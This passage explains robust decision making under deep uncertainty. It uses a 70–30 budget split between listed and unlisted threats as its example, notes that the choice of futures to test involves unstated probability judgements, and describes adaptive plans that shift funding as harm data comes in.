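The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the futures. If the analysts add one in which listed threats cause no harm at all, the largest regret of the 70–30 plan rises from 5 to 14 points. Leaving that future out treats it as too unlikely to matter, which is an unstated probability judgement. The computer also can't test a future that involves something nobody has thought of, so robust decision making helps much more with disputed probabilities than with unawareness.

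Lempert and his colleagues partly deal with this by preferring plans that change as people learn. In their example, economic growth and the environment over the coming century, the plans that did well set near-term goals and relaxed them if they proved too expensive. An agency could likewise start with the 70–30 split and promise to move a tenth of its budget to general measures after any year in which unlisted threats caused more than half the harm. This would work only if that year's harm was small enough to recover from and the agency had kept some of its money and staff free to move.
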